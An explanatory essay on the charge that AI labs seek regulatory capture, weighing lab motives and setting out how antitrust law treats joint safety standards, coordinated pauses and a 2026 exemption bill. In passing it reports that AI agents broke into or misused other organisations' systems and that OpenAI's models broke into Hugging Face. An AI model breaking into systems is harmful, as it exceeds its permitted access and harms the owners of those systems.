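George Stigler, a Chicago economist, set out the standard theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them and that it mostly benefits them. A government can do things for an industry that firms can't do themselves, such as keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. In return, the industry offers politicians votes and money. Consumers may lose more in total than the industry gains, but each loses so little that few learn about the rule or fight it.

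Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, and in states where railways mostly carried long-distance freight, since trucks competed with railways mainly on short trips. But states with better roads also had looser limits, so officials were probably trying to protect the roads as well as the railways.

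A common example of capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines. According to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), the board approved no new trunk carrier (major long-distance airline) in 40 years. The column describes capture as taking control of the officials who enforce a law. Stigler's theory also covers firms that obtain a favourable law, which is closer to what critics accuse AI labs of doing.

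Bruce Yandle, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why moral campaigners and profit-seekers often support the same rule. He used the example of laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained a day without legal competition. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers could supply money.

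The two groups disagree about the details, though. A sincere Baptist, for example, also wants the police to arrest bootleggers. In AI, people who fear a catastrophe are like the Baptists, and a lab that profits from a rule is like the bootleggers. But a single lab, or even a single executive, can be both, which makes motives harder to separate than in Yandle's example.

### The accusers

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the best-known accusation in October 2025, in a reply on X to Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for state regulation that was hurting start-ups (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

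In March 2026 Sacks made a narrower argument on a podcast. He said Anthropic wanted to make companies get permission from Washington before releasing models or selling AI chips abroad. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site, reports that he accepted that Anthropic's motive might be ideological, but said the policy was still a form of capture because it would protect big companies from new entrants.

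By August, Sacks was again saying that Anthropic's strategy was regulatory capture. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports his claim that Anthropic uses fear to get strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. The DMV is the American office that licenses drivers and is notorious for its queues. Sacks predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China's developers carried on. In September, he told the labs that they were free to slow down by themselves and should leave the rest to product liability law, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

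He was responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September. The essay committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators and asked governments to require the same of other frontier labs. A day later Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, attacked the big labs' plans in the company's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* He agrees that AI "needs guardrails" but objects to a few dominant companies writing them, and calls those companies a cartel.

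Gomez's main precedent is credit ratings. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission gave three rating agencies official status without publishing criteria for others to earn it. The agencies took their fees from the companies whose bonds they graded, and later gave top grades to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Gomez says there were still only three agencies 25 years later. The commission had admitted several more by then, but mergers brought the number back to three. The comparison fits the auditors in the White House accord, whom the labs will choose and pay, but it fits California's SB 53 poorly because that law gives no company official status.

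Critics on the left make nearly the opposite complaint to Sacks's. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, describes Anthropic's October draft bill as regulatory capture because it would require so little of the company and weaken the political will for stronger rules. The draft would not have let the government intervene in any of that summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into or misused other organisations' systems. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but would not leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of human extinction distracts from present dangers such as military AI.

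Sacks was attacking a system of approvals, while Merchant was attacking a draft bill that largely avoids one. Their complaints would conflict if they were about the same rule, since one rule can't be so strict that only Anthropic can meet it and so weak that Anthropic needn't change anything. Both complaints can fit Stigler's theory, since an industry may want harsh rules for outsiders and gentle ones for itself.

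### The replies

Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic had supported SB 53 only because Congress was slow, and that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help everyone. He compared disclosure to the labels on food and medicine, and said the aim was to avoid sudden, restrictive regulation like the nuclear industry's.

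Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". He is a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Hoffman also praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Sacks responded by attacking Hoffman's political donations, which had no bearing on whether the praise was deserved.

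In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) wrote that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers. He added that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

In a post on X in August 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the frontier labs and give smaller competitors an advantage. For example, it supports stricter testing for the most capable models than for less capable ones. He also denied that regulation necessarily concentrates power. He argued that good institutions can spread it, just as courts protect weak people better than mobs do. In his view, AI concentrates power even without regulation, because models improve with more computing power and few companies can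 afford the most.

### What each side stands to gain

The accusers have money at stake too. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* points out that Sacks is a venture capitalist who made much of his fortune from technology companies. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in AI start-ups and open-weight developers that would have to follow new rules as they grew. a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), the firm's page for an interview with Sacks, promises to expose a "regulatory capture playbook" and praises open source.

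Cohere competes directly with the labs that Gomez criticises, and its *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) names OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic as rivals. Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, reports a warning from Gomez that also serves the commercial interests of Cohere, a Canadian company selling AI that customers can run on their own machines. When Gomez told Axios (2023) that he welcomed early regulation, he wanted companies that sell to businesses, as Cohere does, to face different rules from companies that sell to consumers.

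Chip makers gain when more companies train and run models, which gives them a reason to oppose limits on open weights or exports. Axios' *What they're saying* (2023) lists Nvidia among Cohere's investors. But Nvidia also agreed in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so its interests are mixed.

When someone has a stake in the outcome, that is a reason to scrutinize what they say. The stake matters most when outsiders can't check the claim, as with Amodei's account of how hard Anthropic tries to help its competitors, or Sacks's account of what Anthropic secretly wants. It matters much less when the claim is about what a statute requires, because anyone can read the statute. Gomez may be right about rating agencies even though he would like to sell more software, and Hoffman's investment doesn't make Anthropic's safety work worse.

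### The argument in four steps

The full charge against a lab has four premises:

1. The lab profits from the rule.
2. The rule costs its rivals more than it costs the lab.
3. The lab sought the rule for that reason.
4. The rule is therefore bad.

The best evidence that the leading labs profit from safety rules is that they already do much of what the rules require. A lab that already pays for a precaution gains from almost any rule that makes its rivals pay for it too. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, as Kahn reports, so the cost of another required report would be negligible. Warnings about AI may also help a lab raise money. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, says both companies presented themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed capital before listing their shares.

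The best objection is that a rule can shorten a leading lab's most profitable period. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who argues that labs earn their high margins in the short time before competitors catch up with a new model. If that period lasts 26 weeks and a rule delays only frontier models by four weeks, the leader loses about 15% of it. If the rule delayed every competitor equally, the leader would keep its advantage and simply earn the money later. Disclosure rules are therefore likely to be profitable for a leading lab, while a delay that applies only to frontier models probably isn't.

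Among rivals, paperwork burdens small firms most, and duties to monitor users burden open-weight developers most. Sacks's fear of long approval queues is also reasonable, since a start-up with one product can run out of money while it waits.

The obvious reply to the charge of capture is that the rules exempt small companies, but Amodei overstates the exemptions. SB 53 still requires a company below its revenue threshold to publish a report on any frontier model it trains and to report incidents, although Amodei wrote in his August post that the law "completely" exempts such companies. Few small companies train frontier models, so the law does spare nearly all start-ups. Size also doesn't explain who objects, since Meta refused to sign the European code although it earns far more than Anthropic.

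The closest thing to direct evidence of Anthropic's motive is an answer Clark gave on a podcast in March 2026. Derek Thompson asked him how Anthropic would spread its approach, since safety at one company would do little good. According to MRC Free Speech America, Clark said that Anthropic was publishing research for government officials and other companies, and that people can more easily manage what they measure. His answer supports the first two steps of the strategic explanation, in which a lab publishes a method and others come to expect it. But Clark did not mention raising competitors' costs, and a lab that sincerely wanted to improve safety would have given the same answer.

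Other labs with similar interests behaved differently, which also counts against the profit motive. OpenAI and Google had published frameworks and could have gained from a law that burdened less prepared rivals. But Anthropic was the only major lab to endorse SB 53 before it passed, and OpenAI said only afterwards that it could "live with" the law. Anthropic may have expected to gain more than the others, cared more about the rule, or disliked state regulation less. Its support also hurt it politically by helping to make an enemy of the president's AI adviser.

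When Sacks said in March that the motive didn't matter, he dropped this part of the charge. His remaining claim, about the effects of a permission system, is easier to check.

**The verdict on the rule.** Even if the first three premises are true, they cover only who gains and why. Whether the rule is good depends on how much harm it prevents and at what cost. In the earlier example of a leader that already takes a precaution, the rule raises the leader's profit by the same amount whether it prevents serious harm or none, and the leader could have lobbied purely for profit in either case. The treaty on CFCs protected the ozone layer even though DuPont expected to profit from it.

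Kahn makes the same point with restaurants. Food safety rules are probably easier for big chains to follow than for small cafés, and they may keep some restaurants from opening. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and its diners are better off with the rules.

The best evidence for the final premise is that rules often turn out badly when the firms they benefit write them. After Congress removed the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of routes and fares in 1978, new airlines entered and average fares fell. This history is a good reason to examine the parts of a proposal where the lab's interests differ from the public's, such as who chooses the auditors and which state laws the proposal would override. It can't replace that examination, because a lab's motives don't determine whether its proposed rule is useful.

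### Exemptions for small firms

A lab that wanted to keep new competitors out would normally oppose exempting them. In July 2025 Anthropic suggested that disclosure rules might start at about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research and equipment. It later supported the higher revenue threshold in California's SB 53, arguing in its endorsement that smaller companies shouldn't bear unnecessary burdens. Anthropic's October 2026 draft bill is evidence on the other side, because it would set the threshold for frontier models at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's.

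The exemptions are only moderately good evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's main American rivals, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, are too big to benefit from them. Start-ups are mostly its customers, so exempting them does Anthropic little harm and may win it some goodwill. The exemptions are evidence against a plan to keep out new entrants, but not against a plan to burden other large labs.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in May 2023 that new laws shouldn't hold back smaller companies or open-source developers. But in March 2025, OpenAI urged the White House to consider banning Chinese models in some settings, and described the open-weight developer DeepSeek as state-controlled. The security concern may be real, but a ban would also remove a cheap competitor. Anthropic's support for limits on chip exports to China could also be suspected of serving its commercial interests.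 Amodei replies that Anthropic gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies.

Google signed the July 2026 letter supporting open-weight models, a position that helps smaller developers. But it had opposed SB 1047, which exempted most of them through its thresholds for computing power and training cost. Meta has consistently defended small and open developers, but it was also defending its own business, because it released open-weight models itself.

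### Rules that bind the lab hardest

A lab's support for a rule is more convincing if the rule would cost that lab more than it would cost rivals. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies' public proposals.

| Company | Control over releases | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could test frontier models and block a release that posed a significant risk of catastrophe | Independent assessors, with random assignment as one way to keep them independent |
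| OpenAI | CAISI would become the central testing body, but OpenAI doesn't address whether it could stop a release | Independent audits under state laws |
| Google | Developers would certify their own models to a body that industry funds and government supervises | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process |
| Meta | No review before release, but labs would give the government partly trained models and technical staff | None mentioned |

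Anthropic's proposal goes furthest because, according to Amodei, its preferred version of pacing would also slow the very best models without constraining those catching up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, considers Anthropic the current leader, so much of the slowdown would fall on the company itself. Karpf still objects to letting a company that is preparing to sell shares decide how the industry should be governed.

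The same proposal is easier for OpenAI to support if OpenAI is behind, because slowing the leader would help it catch up. OpenAI has accepted some delays without a rule requiring them. Kahn reports that it paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, and that some of its largest training runs stayed on hold. But the failure was embarrassing, and that gave OpenAI strong reasons of its own to pause.

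Google's plan would leave companies with more control, since they would certify themselves and auditors would start with the company's own process. Meta argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead. Meta's offer to share unfinished models would require some real work, but it would not let officials stop anything.

Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, proposes a harsher test. If Amodei is sincere, he should support a law requiring companies to release the weights of every model they offer to the public. The law would certainly hurt Anthropic, but someone who believes that powerful models are dangerous has a sincere reason to oppose it, because users could remove the safeguards. A fair test needs a rule that would hurt the lab but still make sense if the lab's stated beliefs were true.

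### Positions from before the money

If someone expressed a view before they could profit from it, that is good evidence that they believed it. Altman called for government regulation of advanced AI on his blog in March 2015, nine months before he and others announced OpenAI. Amodei co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on preventing accidents, while working at Google, years before he helped found Anthropic. DeepMind's founders reportedly insisted on an ethics board when they sold the company to Google in 2014. In 2017, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was already calling people who predicted AI disasters "pretty irresponsible".

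These records make it unlikely that the labs' leaders invented their fears to sell a regulatory strategy, but the records don't explain why a company supports a particular rule at a particular time. In 2023, when OpenAI was clearly ahead, Altman proposed that the government license the most powerful models. In May 2025, when OpenAI faced stronger competitors and a new administration, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By September 2026 he was again calling for regulation, and for independent tests before release. Each position could reflect new evidence about AI, but the first two also suited OpenAI's commercial interests.

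Anthropic's public position has changed less. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, when it was much smaller than OpenAI, and a spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been asking for regulation for several years. Google already had a large AI business when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called for AI regulation in a January 2020 article, so the article is weaker evidence than DeepMind's demand for an ethics board.

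### Private lobbying and public statements

Lobbying often reveals more than speeches, because companies expect fewer people to see it. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately urged European officials not to treat general-purpose models like GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves, while Altman was publicly calling for AI regulation around the world. Altman mainly wanted rules for models more powerful than GPT-3, so the two positions did not quite contradict each other, but the change OpenAI sought would have reduced its own obligations.

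In the same year, three years after Pichai's article, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Google had lobbied against placing the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose AI. Google could reply that Pichai had asked for proportionate rules, not every possible rule. Google has also since signed the European code and published its self-certification plan, so critics can see how much control Google would keep.

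Anthropic's clearest inconsistency is its October draft bill. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Anthropic's public position is that federal law should override state law only if the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own proposal, which includes an agency that can block releases. The draft it offered to lawmakers would have overridden state laws while requiring the agency to persuade a court before it could block a release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Anthropic may have been seeking a compromise that could pass. Even so, the draft is better evidence that the company wants manageable rules than that it plans to burden rivals.

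Other evidence about Anthropic is more favourable. It gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI regulation, which matches what it says in public. Its dispute with the Defense Department over military uses of Claude shows that it will sometimes accept losses for a principle, though the dispute was over its own contracts, not a rule for its competitors.

Meta's lobbying on frontier AI mostly matches its public statements, because it opposes strict rules in both. That consistency doesn't make its position less self-interested. In a different field, Meta has supported rules that would raise other companies' costs. It has campaigned for laws that would make app stores check users' ages, a job that would fall to Apple and Google, which run the main app stores. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Meta was helping to fund a child-safety coalition that lobbied for these laws.

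## When safety standards break competition law

Meta's campaign for age checks in app stores is almost certainly legal in the United States, even if its only aim is to burden Apple and Google. Antitrust law there lets companies ask the government for rules that would hurt their competitors, but it is much harsher on competitors that agree on such rules among themselves. A lab that wants others to meet its safety standards can act in four ways, and the legal risk generally rises from the first to the last.

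| Act | Usual treatment in American law | What can make it unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a method alone | Lawful | Proposing a deal to rivals |
| Lobbying the government for a rule | Protected, even if the aim is to hurt rivals | A sham petition, or perhaps lying to a regulator |
| Writing a standard with competitors | Rule of reason | A rigged process, or shutting out a rival's product without good reason |
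| Agreeing to limit or slow development | Courts may condemn it automatically | The agreement itself |

The main statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Section 2 forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by improper means. Felstead explains that courts judge agreements in two main ways. They condemn some kinds automatically, or "per se", including agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. They judge most others by the rule of reason, under which the plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies can reply that it also helped competition, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

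The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce these laws. State attorneys general and injured companies can also sue, and a company that wins usually collects three times its losses.

### Publishing alone

A lab that publishes a safety method on its own has made no agreement, so Section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply to a rival that adopts the method because customers expect it. Section 2 does cover a company acting alone, but only if the company has a monopoly, or is close to getting one, and has excluded rivals improperly. Giving rivals a free tool is unlikely to exclude them, and hoping that it will raise their costs isn't an offence by itself.

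A public statement can still lead to an antitrust case if it proposes a deal to a competitor. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts, told investors on a call the terms on which the company would end a price war with its only competitor. The Federal Trade Commission called this an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. A lab that offered to delay its next model if a particular rival did the same would run a similar risk. The clauses about competitors in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks have instead mostly let a lab loosen its safeguards when a rival is reckless.

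### Lobbying for a rule

In the early 1950s railways in the north-eastern United States were losing freight to trucks. They hired a publicity firm to turn the public against truckers, and the firm published much of its material under the names of groups that appeared independent. The campaign helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The truckers sued, but in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) the Supreme Court ruled for the railways. It held that the Sherman Act does not stop companies from campaigning together for a law, even if they aim to destroy a competitor and use deceptive publicity. The Court reasoned that applying the Act to such campaigns would interfere with the right to petition the government.

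The Court extended this protection to lobbying of government officials in *Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the coal case behind Williamson's example. The union and the large mines could lawfully ask the Secretary of Labor for a minimum wage that small mines couldn't afford. Their private wage deal might still be unlawful, because the Court held that a union loses its exemption from antitrust law if it agrees with one group of employers to impose a wage on others.

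Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 and its draft bill for Congress are therefore legally safe, whatever its motives. A rival can't sue Anthropic for the cost of obeying a law that Anthropic asked for. If a lab wants to raise its rivals' costs, the legally safest way is to publish a method and then lobby for a law that requires it.

The protection doesn't cover a "sham", such as a baseless lawsuit that a company files only to tie up a competitor. It may not cover lies to a regulator either. In the Unocal petrol case, the Federal Trade Commission ruled in 2004 that a company could lose the protection by deliberately misleading officials who were writing a technical rule. Unocal agreed the following year to stop enforcing its patents, so no court reviewed that ruling. A lab would take the same risk if it told a regulator that its test was free to use while hiding a patent on it.

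### Writing a standard with competitors

A standard that competitors write together is an agreement, so Section 1 applies. Courts normally use the rule of reason because standards can help buyers compare products and can make parts compatible. But a safety standard can also keep a product off the market.

Radiant Burners made a gas heater. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and makers of competing heaters, twice refused to give the heater its seal of approval. Radiant Burners said that its competitors had influenced the association's tests, that the tests weren't objective, and that utilities refused to supply gas for heaters without the seal. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the Supreme Court let the lawsuit go ahead. It decided only that the accusations, if true, would break the law, because a heater is useless without gas and the companies had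 allegedly agreed to withhold it.

In the second case, two volunteers misused a respected standard. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote a safety code for boilers that most states had made law. Hydrolevel sold a device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, and in 1971 it won an important customer from the market leader, McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He helped draft a letter asking the society whether a device like Hydrolevel's was acceptable, and the committee's chairman wrote a reply suggesting it wasn't. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device.

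The engineering society argued that it hadn't approved the scheme or gained from it. The Supreme Court held it liable anyway in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), because the volunteers had appeared to act with its authority. The Court reasoned that liability would push standards bodies to supervise their volunteers. An AI standards body that relies on experts from the labs would need rules on who may interpret its tests as well as who may write them.

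*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) is the most useful of these cases for AI. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 Indian Head asked the association to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires inside walls. Until then the code had approved mostly steel. An expert panel backed the proposal, which then needed a majority at the annual meeting.

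Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, worked with other steel companies to pack the meeting. They recruited 230 new members, including the wife of a sales director, and paid more than $100,000 for their fees and travel. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

Allied Tube argued that its actions counted as lobbying because so many governments copy the code. The Supreme Court disagreed because the association was a private body with no public accountability, and its members included companies with money at stake. A company that helps to decide on a private standard can therefore be liable for the harm the standard does in the market by itself, before any government adopts it. The Court accepted that competitors can write useful standards if they rely on expert judgement or have procedures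 that prevent biased members from taking control.

The jury's findings suggest that good intentions may not protect a lab from liability. The jury found that Allied Tube had broken none of the association's rules and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. It still found that the company had subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade, and it set damages at $3.8 million before tripling.

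### The statute for research ventures and standards bodies

Congress has reduced these risks for some kinds of cooperation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act began in 1984 as a law about joint research, and Congress extended it to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. Under the act, courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason and can't condemn it automatically. If the venture also notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, usually within 90 days, anyone who sues it successfully can collect only actual losses instead of triple that amount. Using the jury's figure in *Allied Tube*, that would be $3.8 million instead of $11.4 million.

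Felstead thinks much AI safety research would qualify. Two labs that designed a test together, or exchanged technical measures of how well a model resists attack, would be doing the kind of research and testing the statute describes. But the statute covers only people making or carrying out a contract, which leaves out informal contact between researchers. It also excludes exchanges of price and cost information that the research doesn't need, agreements to divide a market, and many restrictions on selling a product, so an agreement to hold back a model would probably fall outside it.

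A standards body qualifies only if its procedures are open and balanced, give people a fair hearing and a right of appeal, and aim for consensus. Even then, the protection covers only the body, so the companies that take part in it could still owe triple damages for what they did on the committee. The labs' planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have trouble qualifying if its three founders kept control.

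### Agreeing to slow down

The two-firm market described earlier shows why courts are so suspicious of agreements to limit output. If both firms agree to cut output by a quarter, the price rises from 46.7 to 60 and each firm earns 800 instead of 711, while consumers lose 622. Both firms gain even if the agreement makes nobody safer, so their willingness to sign it is very weak evidence of danger.

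Companies can't justify an agreement whose purpose is to stop competition by arguing that it improves safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethics rule that banned competitive bidding by forbidding members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider this defence. Under the rule of reason, courts judge how an agreement affects competition, so companies can't defend one by arguing that competition itself is bad for the public. The Court added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

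This ruling is awkward for frontier labs because the strongest argument for a joint slowdown is that competition makes them careless. They could more easily defend a standard that makes a product more reliable, since buyers value reliability and can choose better when they know what a product does. That defence is weaker if the standard mainly benefits people other than the buyers, as safeguards against weapons do.

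Agreements to pause come in several forms. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that labs stop work on similar models whenever one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Felstead assesses their four versions:

- If each lab decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If the labs sign a contract to pause, a court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output and condemn it automatically.
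- If each lab signs separately with the same auditor and promises to stop when another lab's model fails, the result may still work like a joint restriction. Objective tests and an independent auditor would strengthen the case for the rule of reason.
- If a law requires the pause, the labs don't break antitrust law by obeying it.

The White House accord does not go nearly as far as the third version, because the auditors check each company's own controls and no company promises to pause when another fails.

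Felstead finds a similar difficulty in OpenAI's charter, which promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project close to building human-level AI. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist another lab without that lab's consent, and the arrangement might then count as an agreement to restrict output.

Courts don't always apply the automatic rule to new kinds of arrangement. In 1984 the Supreme Court struck down limits on televised college football, but it used the rule of reason to do so because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things.

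Encouragement from the White House wouldn't protect the labs either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their joint programme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity because Congress hadn't authorised the programme. The same reasoning would apply if the labs agreed on standards among themselves because the administration told them to.

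### Two disputes over cleaner cars

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four big American car makers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete over devices that reduce pollution. The companies had agreed in 1955 to share their patents on these devices without royalties. According to the government, they had also agreed to fit new devices only on a common date, which held back any company that was ready early.

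The car makers denied the charges and settled later that year, so no court decided what had happened. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential technical information about them. It also restricted joint statements about emission standards to regulators, although *Noerr* would otherwise have protected those statements.

An agreement to share every safety technology for free removes the reward for developing one first, as heavy copying did in Puller's model. The government's more damaging accusation against the car makers was that they had promised to wait for one another. A lab that publishes a method it already uses is in a different position, because it hasn't promised to wait for anyone.

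The European case ended in July 2021, when the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen, with its brands Audi and Porsche, had illegally avoided competing to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Between 2009 and 2014, the companies held technical meetings about a system that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and the distance a car should travel between refills, and exchanged sensitive information about how much fluid their cars would use.

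The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million in total. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million by revealing the cartel. All three companies admitted taking part. It was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel only for restricting technical development, with no price fixing or market sharing. It also told the companies that some of their cooperation was acceptable, namely standardising the filler neck for AdBlue, discussing quality standards for the fluid and developing dosing software together.

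The same distinction applies to AI. Labs could agree on a format for reporting test results, or build testing software together, with little risk of breaking competition law. They would risk breaking it if they agreed not to test more thoroughly than the law requires, or told one another how much safety work each planned to do.

EU law reaches results similar to those of American law, but in a different way. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids agreements that aim to restrict competition or have that effect. An agreement can be exempt if it brings progress that consumers share in, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves real competition in place. The Commission's 2023 guidelines say that a standard will normally be lawful if anyone in the market can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and outsiders can use the standard on fair terms. Fines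 for violating Article 101 can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The European exception may be slightly more favorable to safety agreements. The guidelines let companies count benefits to society if the people who benefit largely overlap with the product's buyers. Since an AI catastrophe could harm almost anyone, labs could argue that their customers would be among those protected. They would have to support this with evidence, and the Commission hasn't ruled on such a case.

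In 2019 the US Justice Department investigated Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they accepted stricter emission limits in a deal with California. It closed the investigation a few months later without taking action.

### The 2026 dispute over an exemption

AI companies have asked for clearer rules for several years. Felstead notes that in 2024 Anthropic urged regulators to explain what safety cooperation antitrust law allows. That December, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission instead withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The guidelines described some cooperation as legally safe, for example where the partners held no more than 20% of a market. That would have been little use to the leading labs, but the guidelines at least explained how officials would analyse a joint project.

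Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the two agencies asked the public for advice on a replacement on 23 February 2026. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, wanted them to presume that genuine joint research on AI helps competition if it is limited to work such as testing. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, sounded cautious. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) says he wants America to be "a giant in the AI space" without companies "running afoul" of the rules on sharing information.

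Members of Congress tried to settle the matter by statute. In June, Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed an exemption in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). On 23 July, he joined Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representative George Whitesides in introducing a separate bipartisan bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Schiff's office, lists Google as the only frontier lab among the endorsers.

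The sponsors' main example is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. They say Chinese labs do this to American models on a huge scale. The bill also covers weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control over AI, and AI that dangerously improves itself.

The bill would create two exemptions. Companies could exchange information or help one another deal with a listed risk. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, development or testing of AI if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. They would not need to wait for approval.

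A company that relied on either exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk. Under the bill's definition, no more than an insubstantial part of the action could serve any other purpose. A lab that joined an agreement largely to burden its rivals would lose the exemption, at least if someone could expose its motive. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop even a sincere agreement if it was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall.

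The safeguards are weaker for joint slowdowns than for sharing information. The U.S. Senate text states that the exemption for sharing information doesn't permit price fixing, market division or boycotts, but it doesn't say the same about the exemption for delays and limits. It also doesn't require the limits to apply to the signatories' own models. A group of labs could at least argue that the exemption covered an agreement to restrict an outsider's model, although the group would still have to prove the agreement's exclusive purpose.

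The notice would also stay secret, so a rival might not learn of an agreement until it felt the effects. By contrast, the agencies publish the notices that companies file under the research-venture statute. Latta's June version would have sent notices to the Federal Trade Commission as well and let it seek an injunction, but the July bill does neither.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the most detailed case for the bill. It was written by people who had developed an earlier proposal and advised the sponsors. According to the article, company lawyers stop researchers from contacting their counterparts at other labs because judging the legal risk takes too long. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that, because of antitrust concerns, members "have not had a conversation about how to counter" distillation. Official advice on a specific plan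 often takes months, and general guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs or stop claims under state law.

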